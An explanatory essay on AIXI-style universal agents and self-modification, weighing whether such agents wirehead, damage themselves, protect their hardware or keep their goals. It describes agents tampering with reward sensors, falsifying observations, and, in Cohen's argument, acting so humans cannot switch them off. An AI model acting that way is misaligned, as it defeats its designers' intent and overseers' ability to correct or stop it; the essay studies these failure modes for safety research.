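# Do self-modifying universal agents acquire goals about external objects, or do they wirehead?

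## What a universal agent is, and what it means for one to rewrite itself

A universal agent is a mathematical model of an ideal decision-maker that starts with no particular knowledge of its environment and can learn any environment that a computer program could generate. At every step it weighs all the programs that fit what has happened so far and picks the action with the highest expected value. The best-known universal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI maximises reward, a number it receives along with its other inputs. Nobody can build AIXI, because its definition calls for unlimited computation, but it is precise enough to prove things about. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) defended the study of such models on roughly those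 grounds, arguing that a formal agent lets researchers work out how a whole class of designs would behave before anyone has built one.

AIXI's definition places the agent outside the world it acts on. A real machine would be inside the world, made of parts it could reach and running code it could perhaps edit. Views differ on what an agent like AIXI would come to pursue if it could rewrite itself. They range from the external objects its designers had in mind to a reward signal it has learned to set for itself.

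### Actions, percepts and the rule that joins them

The model divides time into cycles. In each cycle the agent sends out an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward. Nonzero rewards can be rare. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and its environment as Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its action on a tape that the environment reads, and the environment writes the percept on a tape that the agent reads. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access. Most of the problems with self-modification arise from these private tapes.

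If the agent knew how its environment behaved, choosing would be a matter of calculation: run through the possible courses of action, add up the expected rewards, take the best. AIXI does not know, so it averages over every environment that a program could produce, with more weight on shorter programs. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the whole rule in one line. It is easier to follow in two, with $e_i$ short for the percept of cycle $i$, that is, the observation $o_i$ together with the reward $r_i$:

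$$w(e_1 \dots e_m \mid a_1 \dots a_m) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$\text{action in cycle } k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,[\,r_k + \dots + r_m\,]\; w(e_1 \dots e_m \mid a_1 \dots a_m)$$

The first line gives the weight $w$ of a possible course of events. The letter $q$ stands for a program, a candidate for the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The sum includes only programs that turn the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ into exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. Each contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so every extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ are AIXI's prior, the credence it gives each environment before it has any experience.

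In the second line, the agent uses those weights to choose an action. The bracket contains the total reward from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$ of the agent's life. To its left, sums and maxima alternate in order of time, because the agent sees each percept before it chooses its next action. Each sum averages over the percepts that might arrive in a cycle, and each maximum picks the best action for that cycle. The "arg max" at the front returns the best action rather than its value.

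Suppose, as a toy case, that only two programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12 (in truth there are always infinitely many). The 10-bit program has four times the weight of the 12-bit one, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Both programs output a reward of 1 if the agent presses the left button. If it presses the right button, the 10-bit program outputs 0 and the 12-bit program outputs 10. The expected reward is 1 for left and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for right, so with one cycle to go AIXI presses right, even though it will probably get nothing. If the reward is 0, the 12-bit program no longer fits the history and drops out of the sum. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

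Such an agent could maximise something other than reward. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* keeps the loop and the expected-value calculation but lets three parts vary: a prior over environments, a utility function that scores any history of interaction between 0 and 1, and a horizon function that sets how much each future step counts. The agent is AIXI when the utility function is the latest reward and the prior is the one above. Other utility functions give an agent that tries to reach a fixed goal once, one that tries to predict its own inputs, and one that tries to rule out as many environments as it can. The implications for self-modification differ a good deal between these agents.

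### AIXItl, the version that a computer could run

No program computes AIXI's choices exactly. Hutter called the rule limit-computable, which means a program could keep improving its guess at the right action, but the guess would never become certain. He constructed AIXItl to get a program that halts, where *l* stands for a length and *t* for a time.

A policy is a rule that turns a history into an action. AIXItl considers only policies that some program of at most *l* bits can carry out in at most *t* steps per cycle. In each cycle, every candidate must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. AIXItl runs them all and takes the action with the highest estimate.

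Under that arrangement, candidates with inflated estimates would always be chosen. AIXItl therefore first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and admits only the candidates it finds proven never to overestimate their own expected reward. If a candidate runs out of time in a cycle, its estimate for that cycle is set to 0.

In his 2003 paper, Hutter proves that AIXItl does at least as well as any program of length at most *l* that runs for at most *t* steps per cycle, when programs are compared by the rewards that can be proved for them. A program that acts well but has no provable estimate of its reward gets no credit. AIXItl takes about *t* · 2^*l* steps per cycle, in addition to the search for proofs. Even for 100-bit programs, 2^*l* is about 10^30, so AIXItl is computable but impractical.

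Hutter also considered limiting the environments that the agent takes into account, which would perhaps have been more natural, but he gave up the idea. Such an agent beats only rivals that plan by brute force within the same limits, and he pointed out that a brute-force chess player with a reasonable time limit plays very badly. The standard for the estimates in AIXItl is still the full prior over all programs.

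Looser approximations do run on real machines. One, which samples possible futures at random, learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker without being told the rules.

### The Cartesian boundary

The Cartesian boundary, named after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, is the assumption that the agent's computation lies outside the environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) state this assumption in terms of AIXI's policy, which is fixed and never overwritten by anything in the environment. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons, and has no reason to think that the game is simulating him.

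*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise without the boundary between agent and environment, uses the same picture. Its game player, Alexei, is the kind of agent AIXI describes. He can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about his own brain. The other character, Emmy, is part of the world she reasons about, smaller than it and made of the same stuff. She has no clean input and output channels, and she can reason about and alter herself.

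AIXI cannot modify itself because its code is not on any tape that the environment can write to, and none of its actions can change the rule that picks its actions. Its formula also leaves out this possibility, since it maximises over every action up to cycle $m$ on the assumption that the same maximisation will be in force each time.

AIXI's prior is a further obstacle because it covers only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if one agent runs AIXI and its environment contains another agent that does too, the true environment is more complex than any of the first agent's hypotheses, so no amount of evidence can lead the agent to it. The same is true of an environment that contains the agent's own computation. Heinisch, in *Universal agents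 and utility functions*, argued less formally that even if one grants that any running version would have to be computable, AIXI would need to simulate AIXI simulating AIXI, and so on without end.

AIXItl avoids this second obstacle because it is an ordinary, though extremely slow, program that another program could contain. But the first obstacle remains. Hutter defined AIXItl with the same loop and private tapes, so nothing in the environment can reach its code.

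Reflective AIXI, one proposed repair, widens the class of hypotheses to machines that can consult a special oracle, which brings the agent and its environments to the same level of computational difficulty. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it, but they note that it still has unlimited computation and that nobody has worked out how it would treat its own improvement. Self-AIXI, another proposal, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 extension in which the agent reasons over environments that may contain other universal agents.

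The most obvious repair is to have the universal prior predict actions and percepts together as a single string, so that the same rules account for both. Wyeth and Hutter tested this in one of the simplest possible environments, which returns each action unchanged as the percept. They proved that for some action sequences, the probability the prior assigns to the correct percepts falls towards zero. This result is limited because an adversary has to choose those sequences, and the agent may never produce one by itself. With a standard correction that makes the probabilities add up to one, the agent does learn every deterministic environment. These results don't show what an agent would do with access to its own code.

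In practice, the boundary between agent and environment does not hold because, as Heinisch observed, any version of AIXI that runs on hardware has that hardware in its environment. A powerful agent must then consider what its actions do to its own source code and data. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and asked whether it would improve itself, tamper with its reward or commit suicide. He gave quick guesses and called many of these questions "essentially unexplored". Answering them with more than guesses requires a model in which the agent can change, and such a model is no longer AIXI as defined. Results about self-modifying universal agents are therefore about altered versions of AIXI, and some of them depend on how it was altered.

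### Two ways to let the agent change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, altered the actions. In their model an action is a pair. One half does something in the world, and the other half names the policy that will choose the next action. That policy chooses an action and a further policy, and so on down the line. An agent that names its current policy every time has left itself alone. (The model needs names because there are always more policies than actions, so an action cannot contain an arbitrary policy. Computer programs serve well as names.)

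In a variant of the model, the agent's action specifies its next utility function, and the agent then acts optimally according to that function. This variant is nearly equivalent to the original model because every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as the one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy would have chosen. Any change of behaviour can therefore be expressed as a change of utility function. The two versions differ only if the agent evaluates its future by its future utility function.

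In this model, an agent modifies itself when it replaces the rule that maps its history to its actions. Ordinary learning does not count, because a program that updates a table of action values as it gathers experience is still following one fixed rule, even though its behaviour changes. The replacement can be deliberate, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. It can also happen by accident. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer.

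In this model, the agent can make any change to itself at any moment, the change always takes effect, and the agent knows what it is choosing. Nobody else can alter the agent or reverse its changes, and its percepts do not depend on how it has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues admit that these assumptions overestimate the power of a real machine. They argue that if an agent with every opportunity to modify itself would decline, then an agent with fewer opportunities is no worse off.

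In Ring and Orseau's model, the text of the agent's program is inside the environment, which can read and write it, while an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. In each cycle, the environment sends this computer an observation and the current text of the program. The computer runs the program, which outputs an action in the world, a setting for a "delusion box" that can alter the agent's inputs before they reach it, and a proposed text for the next version of the program.

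The agent only proposes its next program, and the environment decides what text comes back in the next cycle. That text might be the new version, the old version, or something a human typed. The agent can therefore lose its program without choosing to, which is why Ring and Orseau speak of mortality. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an agent comes to harm only by choosing a bad successor. Studying whether a universal agent would protect its hardware requires a model like Ring and Orseau's, because Everitt and colleagues' model contains no threat to the hardware.

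Even here, part of the boundary remains, because the computer that runs the code cannot be modified. Orseau and Ring later went further and modeled the agent as a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

### Wireheading and goal rewriting

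The word "wireheading" goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry of their brains. Muehlhauser and Hibbard recount that the rats pressed it repeatedly, even instead of eating. An artificial agent wireheads when it takes control of its reward, or of the evidence of its success, instead of doing what the reward or evidence was meant to measure.

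Goal rewriting is different from wireheading. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. The agent finds a bug that lets it submit a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. Submitting that command would rewrite its goal. If the agent instead leaves its utility function alone and tampers with the chessboard program so that the program sends a high reward without a win, it is wireheading, but its goal is still "the latest reward".

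Authors draw the line between wireheading and self-modification in different places. Everitt and colleagues write that wireheading "is not a form of self-modification" and cover it in a separate paper, while Heinisch counts rewriting a utility function as a type of wireheading. Her main case is Orseau and Ring's Simpleton Gambit, in which the agent is offered maximal utility from then on in exchange for becoming a simpleton that always takes the same default action.

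She understandably treats wireheading and goal rewriting as the same, since an observer would see much the same thing in both cases, a top score and no work getting done. But an agent that wireheads succeeds by its current standard, whereas an agent that rewrites its goal may succeed only by the standard it has afterwards. A safeguard against one therefore may not work against the other. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own main theorem, which concerns changes to the utility function and leaves open whether the agent would falsify the percepts that the function takes as input. Using "wireheading" only for control of reward or evidence keeps the two problems separate.

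### Four outcomes and a robot that makes widgets

The literature contains four main answers to the question of what a self-modifying universal agent would end up doing.

- It takes control of its reward, or of its evidence of success, and the task behind the reward drops out of its plans.
- It damages or disables itself, because its calculations do not register what it stands to lose.
- It makes the protection of its own hardware and code its overriding aim.
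- It keeps the goal it started with and turns down changes that would make its later self worse at pursuing that goal.

An agent could both wirehead and acquire goals about external objects. For example, an agent that has captured its reward might well guard the hardware that delivers it. The outcome also depends largely on how the designer sets up the agent's value function, especially whether the agent judges the future by its current utility function or by the one it will have later, and whether it foresees what a modification will do.

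A small example makes the options easier to compare. A robot stands in a workshop. At each step it makes a widget with probability 0.6, and a sensor reports each widget to the robot as a reward of 1. A step without a widget brings 0. The robot's discount factor is 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of a reward now, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and so on. If the robot works for ever, its expected discounted reward is

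0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.6 + … = 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.

About 3.9 of that 6 comes from the first ten steps, so the robot is fairly impatient, though not blind to the future.

Besides working, the robot can modify itself in three ways. It can rewire the sensor, which changes its percepts but not its program. It can rewrite its utility function, as the chess agent could. Or it can dismantle parts of itself, including parts it needs to make widgets or compute anything. The figures are for a robot that has already learned the odds in its workshop. A universal agent would have to infer them from its history and rely on its prior for any option it had never tried.

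The sum of 6 counts sensor reports, while the people who built the robot presumably care about widgets. As long as the robot just works, each widget produces one report, so a utility function that scored the widgets themselves would also put the value of working at 6. The number of reports no longer matches the number of widgets when the robot touches the sensor.

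## The case that the agent takes control of its reward

Suppose the widget robot needs one step to rewire its sensor so that the sensor reports a widget every time, whether or not there is one. The robot earns nothing during that step and 1 in every step after it:

0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

Working for ever is worth 6, so a robot that maximises reward will rewire the sensor. It may have an accurate model of the sensor and predict that every report will be false, but this doesn't lower its utility, which depends on the reports and not on the widgets.

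The outcome depends on the figures. A robot that already made widgets with probability 0.95 would leave the sensor alone, because its work would be worth 9.5. The original robot would also leave it alone if rewiring took five steps, because the rewards would start later and be worth only 5.9. But both exceptions arise because the robot discounts future rewards heavily. The less it discounts them, the less the reward lost while rewiring matters. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the more productive robot would get 99 from rewiring and 95 from working. The original robot would get 95 from the five-step rewiring and 60 from working.

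The wireheading view requires little more than this. It applies even to AIXI as Hutter defined it, because a sensor is part of the environment.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau made the argument general in 2011. Before they let the environment touch the agent's program, they consider an agent that can alter its inputs and nothing else. They divide its environment in two. The inner environment contains the world in which the designers want something done, and the delusion box stands between that world and the agent. At step $t$ the inner environment sends out an observation $o^e_t$, the box applies a function $d$ to it, and the agent receives the result:

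$$o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t)$$

The agent writes $d$ itself. Each action $a_t$ contains a program for the box and an action for the inner environment. At the start the box passes every observation through unchanged.

The box stands for any means a machine could use to alter its own inputs, such as a wire, a camera lens or a line of software. The agent does not know beforehand that its actions have two parts and must learn this from experience, like any other regularity. To the agent, the box and the inner environment are a single environment that a program could generate. AIXI's prior therefore already includes such environments, and the Cartesian boundary between agent and environment does not move.

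To determine when a reward-maximising agent would use the delusion box, Ring and Orseau compare a pessimistic estimate of the reward from using it with an optimistic estimate of the reward from not using it. Rewards range from 0 to 1. The agent assigns probability $P(DB)$ to the existence of a delusion box and expects a reward of $\bar r$ per step if it leaves the box alone.

An agent that uses the box programs it to output a reward of 1. If the box exists, the agent gets 1. If there is no box, assume the worst, a reward of 0. Then

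$$v(\text{use}) \ge P(DB) \cdot 1$$

An agent that does not use the box gets $\bar r$ in the worlds that have one. In the worlds that have none, assume the best, a reward of 1. Then

$$v(\text{not use}) \le P(DB)\cdot \bar r + (1 - P(DB))\cdot 1 = 1 - P(DB)\,(1-\bar r)$$

The agent will use the box, at the latest, when the lower limit on the value of using it passes the upper limit on the value of abstaining. Collecting the terms in $P(DB)$ gives

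$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

The more reward an agent expects from honest work, the more certain it has to be. The threshold is 0.5 for an agent that expects nothing, 1/1.4 (about 0.71) for one that expects 0.6 per step, and about 0.91 for one that expects 0.9.

These thresholds are upper limits, and an agent may well use the box sooner. Suppose the widget robot loses only one step's work if it tries to rewire its sensor and fails. If $p$ is the probability that rewiring works, trying is worth $9p + 5.4(1-p)$, where 5.4 is the value of starting work one step late. This exceeds 6, the value of starting work immediately, when $p$ is greater than 1/6.

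The inequality is sound, but Ring and Orseau do not derive the probability it uses. They assume that the agent has explored its environment until its estimate of $P(DB)$ is high enough. A universal agent won't always explore that much. Later in the paper, they use a proof technique from Orseau's work on AIXI to show that an agent can reach a point after which it never tries a particular action again. Such an agent might never discover a delusion box in its environment.

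Once the agent has found the box, though, better reasoning does not stop the agent from using it. Ring and Orseau note that the Gödel machine's proof requirement would not prevent this, because the box really does raise expected utility. They compare the agent with a human drug user but see one large difference. The agent can overwrite its reward and leave all its other observations unchanged, so it continues to reason and receive information about the world. It remains competent and could use that competence to protect its supply of reward.

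### Agents that maximise something else

Removing the reward does not by itself solve the problem. Ring and Orseau also consider three universal agents that do not maximize reward, and two of them use the box when given access to it.

The goal-seeking agent has a goal that it can reach at most once. It judges success from its observations alone, and the value of success halves with every step that passes. Let $|o^+|$ be the length of the shortest series of observations that would count as success, and $l$ the number of steps it would take to succeed in the inner environment. Faking success is worth at least $P(DB)\cdot 2^{-|o^+|}$ and real success at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent uses the box no later than when

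$$P(DB) > 2^{\,|o^+| - l}$$

If three observations would satisfy the goal and achieving it honestly takes ten steps, the threshold is $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%. Each further step on the honest route halves the threshold, so such an agent is most likely to cheat on hard goals. If achieving the goal takes no longer than faking it, the threshold is 1 and the agent has no reason to cheat under this argument.

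The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining prior weight, so a good universal predictor makes about $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ mistakes before it has learned an environment $q$ with prior weight $\rho(q)$. If the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$ and all the environments with a delusion box have a combined weight of 1/16, the agent needs roughly 1,000 mistakes to learn how its world works, but only about four to learn that it has a box. Once the environments with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output something perfectly predictable and makes no more mistakes.

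To score well, both of these agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them to their environment. The reward-maximising agent needs to replace only its reward, a single number.

The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite aim from the prediction-seeking one. It tries to eliminate as many environments as it can, weighted by their prior, by some fixed point in the future. The delusion box is useless for this because every environment containing one would display whatever the agent programs the box to display, so none of them is eliminated. Only observations from the inner environment can distinguish these environments, and using the box blocks those observations.

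Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and support them with "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. For the reward-maximising and goal-seeking agents, the arguments are short calculations that hold if we accept the estimate of $P(DB)$. The argument for the prediction-seeking agent is more informal. The result for the knowledge-seeking agent is the most limited, because it covers only an idealised version that already knows the true environment when it chooses its actions. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly but don't show it. They also claim only that the agent will not use the box consistently, so it may still use it occasionally.

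They nevertheless conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. That conclusion seems hasty. A knowledge-seeking robot built to make widgets would not fool itself by tampering with its widget sensor, but it would make widgets only for as long as doing so taught it something.

### Whether every agent has a reward to seize

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents use the box because their utility functions depend only on their inputs. Daniel Dewey, among others, proposed agents that would learn a utility function instead of maximising a reward. Tyler (2011) opened a newsgroup thread about Dewey's paper, *Learning What to Value*, in which Curt Welch argued that no such proposal could work.

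Welch argued that any machine that maximises an expected value must contain hardware that calculates the value. One can then regard the machine as two machines, a calculator and a chooser that picks actions to maximise the calculator's output. The calculator is a physical thing that the agent could alter, whether one calls it part of the agent or part of the environment. An agent of unbounded intelligence would eventually realise this, so in Welch's view wireheading is always possible.

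Tyler partly agreed. He expected systems like Dewey's to wirehead unless their designers took special care, but he did not think all such systems would. He also thought the calculator's location made some difference. If it is part of the agent, the designer can build in the goal directly, while an agent with an external reward has to work out the goal from the signal. Welch allowed that there might be many workarounds. In some designs, the value might be so entangled with the rest of the machinery that the agent would break itself before it could wirehead. He expected an arms race between such protections and the agents' intelligence.

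Welch's argument shows that a capable enough agent could alter a reward calculator made of hardware, but not that the agent would gain by doing so. The agent gains only if it scores its plans by what the calculator will output afterwards. A reward maximiser does this, since it values a plan by the reward that will arrive. An agent might instead score its plans with its current calculator, which need not give a high score to a future in which the calculator is broken.

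For agents that do run on reward, a program usually calculates the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this program the implemented reward function. It takes in information about the state of the world and returns a number. The agent may have an incentive to change the program's source code or overwrite its output. Designers often train reward functions on human feedback because good ones are hard to write by hand, so the agent could also distort the feedback or supply its own update that always returns the maximum reward. People can readily see how such exploits would raise the reward, and the paper finds no principled reason why an advanced learning system could not see this too. For AIXI, replacing the program would be wireheading rather than goal rewriting, because the program only sends the reward, like the widget robot's sensor.

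### Why an agent would go looking for the shortcut

Ring and Orseau begin with an agent that has already discovered the delusion box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to show why a capable agent would look for one.

Cohen explained their thought experiment in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The experiment starts with a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The number is always right, so nobody has to define what people want. A camera points at the screen, software reads the number off the image, and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

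Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced so far. The distal hypothesis, named for referring to something far from the agent, is that the reward equals the number on the screen. The proximal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the camera detects. Nothing has ever come between the screen and the camera, so the two numbers have always agreed.

The agent can test the hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Because the agent's inputs depend on the camera, the reward will then depend on the number on the paper. This refutes the distal hypothesis, so the agent now expects the most reward from controlling what the camera sees, and the state of the world matters only as far as it affects the camera's view.

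The argument rests on six assumptions, which run roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which means that it weighs what an experiment costs against what it would learn.
3. It does not start with so strong a bias towards the distal hypothesis that it disregards the proximal one.
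4. It can test the two against each other cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The last two assumptions extend the argument from tampering to disaster. People would notice an agent that covered its camera with paper and would switch it off, so to maximise reward over the long run it has to make sure that they can't. When an interviewer suggested that the agent might seal itself in and show itself pieces of paper, Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. An agent that picks whatever action maximises reward would still act to cut a one-in-a-million risk of interruption to one in ten million, since its design gives it no reason to save effort. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and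 Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". The claim that the agent would tamper depends only on the first four assumptions, so one can accept it and still reject that conclusion.

Critics have mostly disputed the first assumption, arguing that a trained agent may collect a great deal of reward without pursuing reward. Cohen defends it with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to spend the first few rounds of each game guessing what earns points and testing the guesses. He accepts that a narrower task might not require this. The dispute hardly affects AIXI, which by definition considers every computable hypothesis. The second assumption also holds for AIXI, because it plans over all the percepts that might follow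 an action and so takes account of what the action would teach it. Cohen does not think the second assumption has to hold for other agents. He told Hear This Idea that he had designed an agent for which it fails, though he expects normal progress in the field to produce agents for which it holds.

The third and fourth assumptions remain, and the third is the most open to dispute for a universal agent. Cohen says that whether it holds depends on the setting, and he gives a chess program as an example where it fails. The hypothesis "I get a reward when I win" is far simpler than one that includes the planet Earth, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and a reward that depends on what that computer records. A rational agent would not use moves to test the more complicated hypothesis, and it is hard to see how it could, since it can only move chess pieces. An agent that works in the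 real world has to model cameras and computers anyway, and once it does, the proximal hypothesis is only slightly more complex to represent than the distal one.

The widget robot gives a sense of how much the bias and the agent's patience each matter. Suppose it has two hypotheses, that its reward follows widgets and that its reward follows the sensor's output, and that the program for the sensor hypothesis is ten bits longer. Under AIXI's prior, the sensor hypothesis then has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Rewiring is the test, and if the reward turns out to follow widgets after all, the robot has lost one step's work. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, trying pays when

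$$p > \frac{1.5\,(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the threshold is the 1/6 from before, and the robot keeps working. At $\gamma = 0.9999$ it is about 1 in 6,700, and the robot runs the test. A difference of 20 bits would deter even the patient robot, because it makes the probability of the sensor hypothesis about one in a million. So a long horizon can make up for a lot of bias, but not an unlimited amount. The same formula suggests why Cohen regards myopic agents, which care only about the next few rewards, as a possible way to avoid the problem.

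One of the interviewers proposed creating the bias on purpose by covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that these rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the agent needs some signal to tell it so, such as a button that someone presses. The proximal hypothesis then only has to become "the number the camera sees, as long as nobody presses the button", which is a bit more complicated but still fits all the data. He thought that a long series of such measures might conceivably make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and said he would be interested to see people try.

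The interviewers also asked why the agent would stop at the camera. It could presumably find a still more proximal hypothesis, on which reward is the value in some memory cell, and edit the cell. Cohen answered that a quick hack would not be enough under any hypothesis of this kind, because an agent that set the cell to its maximum and did nothing else would predict that someone would shut it down the next day. He added that an agent already almost certain of maximal reward has good reason not to take its own computer apart, in case something goes wrong. Both points concern how the agent would keep receiving reward, and neither gives it a reason to go back to improving the world.

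Cohen's argument improves on the delusion box because it explains how the agent learns about the shortcut. But like the earlier argument, it needs an agent that maximises reward. By experimenting with the paper, the agent learns what its reward depends on. An agent whose utility function scored the number on the screen could run the same experiment and learn the same fact about the camera, but it would have no use for that fact, except perhaps to keep the lens clear.

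### Wireheading in small grid worlds

A few simulations have given approximations of AIXI the chance to tamper with their reward. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) began by listing the places where an agent could interfere. They drew causal diagrams linking the agent's actions to its reward and looked for links that the designer did not intend. Actions are supposed to affect only the state of the world, but a partially embedded agent can also affect the machinery that turns that state into a reward.

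| What the agent alters | Effect | When the agent gains by it | In the experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | The maximum reward arrives, whatever happened | Always | Yes |
| Reward function | Every state earns the maximum reward | Always | Yes |
| Observation signal | The agent receives only the most rewarding observation | If reward depends on observations | Yes |
| Observation function | Every state produces the most rewarding observation | If reward depends on observations | Yes |
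| Belief | The agent's memory holds the most rewarding belief | If reward depends on beliefs | No |
| Belief-update rule | Every observation counts as evidence for that belief | If reward depends on beliefs | No |

The third column shows how fixing one problem can create another. A cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt can avoid the loss by closing its eyes. Its designers might therefore reward it for believing that the room is clean, since closing one's eyes is no evidence of cleanliness. But a robot that can edit its own memory could write in whichever belief earns the most reward. Majha and colleagues considered whether an agent that updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires would be safe from this, and left the question open.

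They distinguished wireheading from specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function without tampering with the machinery that produces the reward. In their example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle one spot collecting points and never reached the finish line. They conjectured that every conflict between an agent's goals and its designer's is either wireheading or specification gaming.

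The experiments used AIXIjs, a JavaScript simulation platform that includes an approximation of AIXI. The agent plans by sampling possible futures. It moves around a square grid, between 7 and 20 cells a side, with empty tiles, walls and a dispenser that gives a high reward with a fixed probability. The agent loses a little reward for moving and more for bumping into a wall. It knows the layout from the start, except for the dispenser's location.

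The grid also has a blue tile, and stepping on it tampers with the agent in one of four ways. In a demonstration already in AIXIjs, the tile replaces every later reward with the largest whole number that JavaScript can safely handle, roughly 10^16. Majha and colleagues added three variants. One changes the reward function so that every state gives the maximum reward, another replaces the agent's observations so that it seems to be surrounded by dispensers, and the third changes the observation function so that every tile looks like a dispenser.

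The simulated agents wireheaded in all four set-ups, though not every time, because an agent with limited computing power can fail to notice the opportunity. They did so consistently when the experimenters set a long enough planning horizon. The widget robot's arithmetic has the same pattern, in which tampering reduces reward at first and increases it later.

Little more can be concluded from the result. The paper illustrates the behaviour with pictures of individual runs and does not report how often each agent wireheaded at each horizon. A reward of 10^16 would outweigh anything else on the grid, so an agent that looked far enough ahead to find it would decline it only if its planner were faulty. The four variants also differ more in their code than in the agent's task, which is always to walk to one tile and collect the maximum reward from then on. Majha and colleagues also admit a difficulty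 with their definition of wireheading. It includes any action on the agent's own machinery, so an agent that corrected a mistake in its reward function, or improved the way it gathers observations, would be classed as a wireheader.

The larger gap is that the agents already knew the map, apart from the dispenser, so they presumably did not need to form the hypothesis that a tile could change their rewards, or give up reward to test it. The simulations confirm that a reward maximiser takes a shortcut it can foresee, but they do not test whether an agent with AIXI's prior would come to give that hypothesis enough weight to try an unmarked shortcut.

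## The case that the agent damages or disables itself

A robot that has rewired its sensor still needs a working processor to collect its rewards. Suppose the robot can scrap one of its own parts and use the metal to finish a widget at once, for a certain reward of 1. It expects to work as usual afterwards, so it predicts

1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4.

Ordinary work is worth 6, and the robot expects 6.4 from scrapping the part, so it scraps it. The part was its processor, so the robot never makes another widget. The true value of scrapping it was 1, which is 5 less than ordinary work.

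The error is in the term 0.9 × 6, which is based on the assumption that the robot will still be choosing actions at the next step. AIXI's formula relies on the same assumption in every cycle.

### The anvil problem

The usual example of this mistake is an agent that drops an anvil on its own head to see what will happen. Bensinger (2014) presented the argument in *The Problem with AIXI* as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Much of the argument comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

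AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print percepts. They can describe a future of dull or painful percepts, but they cannot describe the agent's absence. AIXI would therefore extrapolate from its past experience to predict what it will perceive after an anvil destroys it. Bensinger suggests that an agent raised in a laboratory would expect to see more of the laboratory. If it had noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect a clearer view once the camera was gone.

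Xia proposes giving the agent a scanner that reports the state of each of the agent's transistors, so that the agent learns how its computations correspond to its body. Bensinger replies that the agent would learn only to predict the scanner's reports. It would still assume that its future actions will come from its reasoning about its memories, because that assumption is built into the formula and no evidence can revise it.

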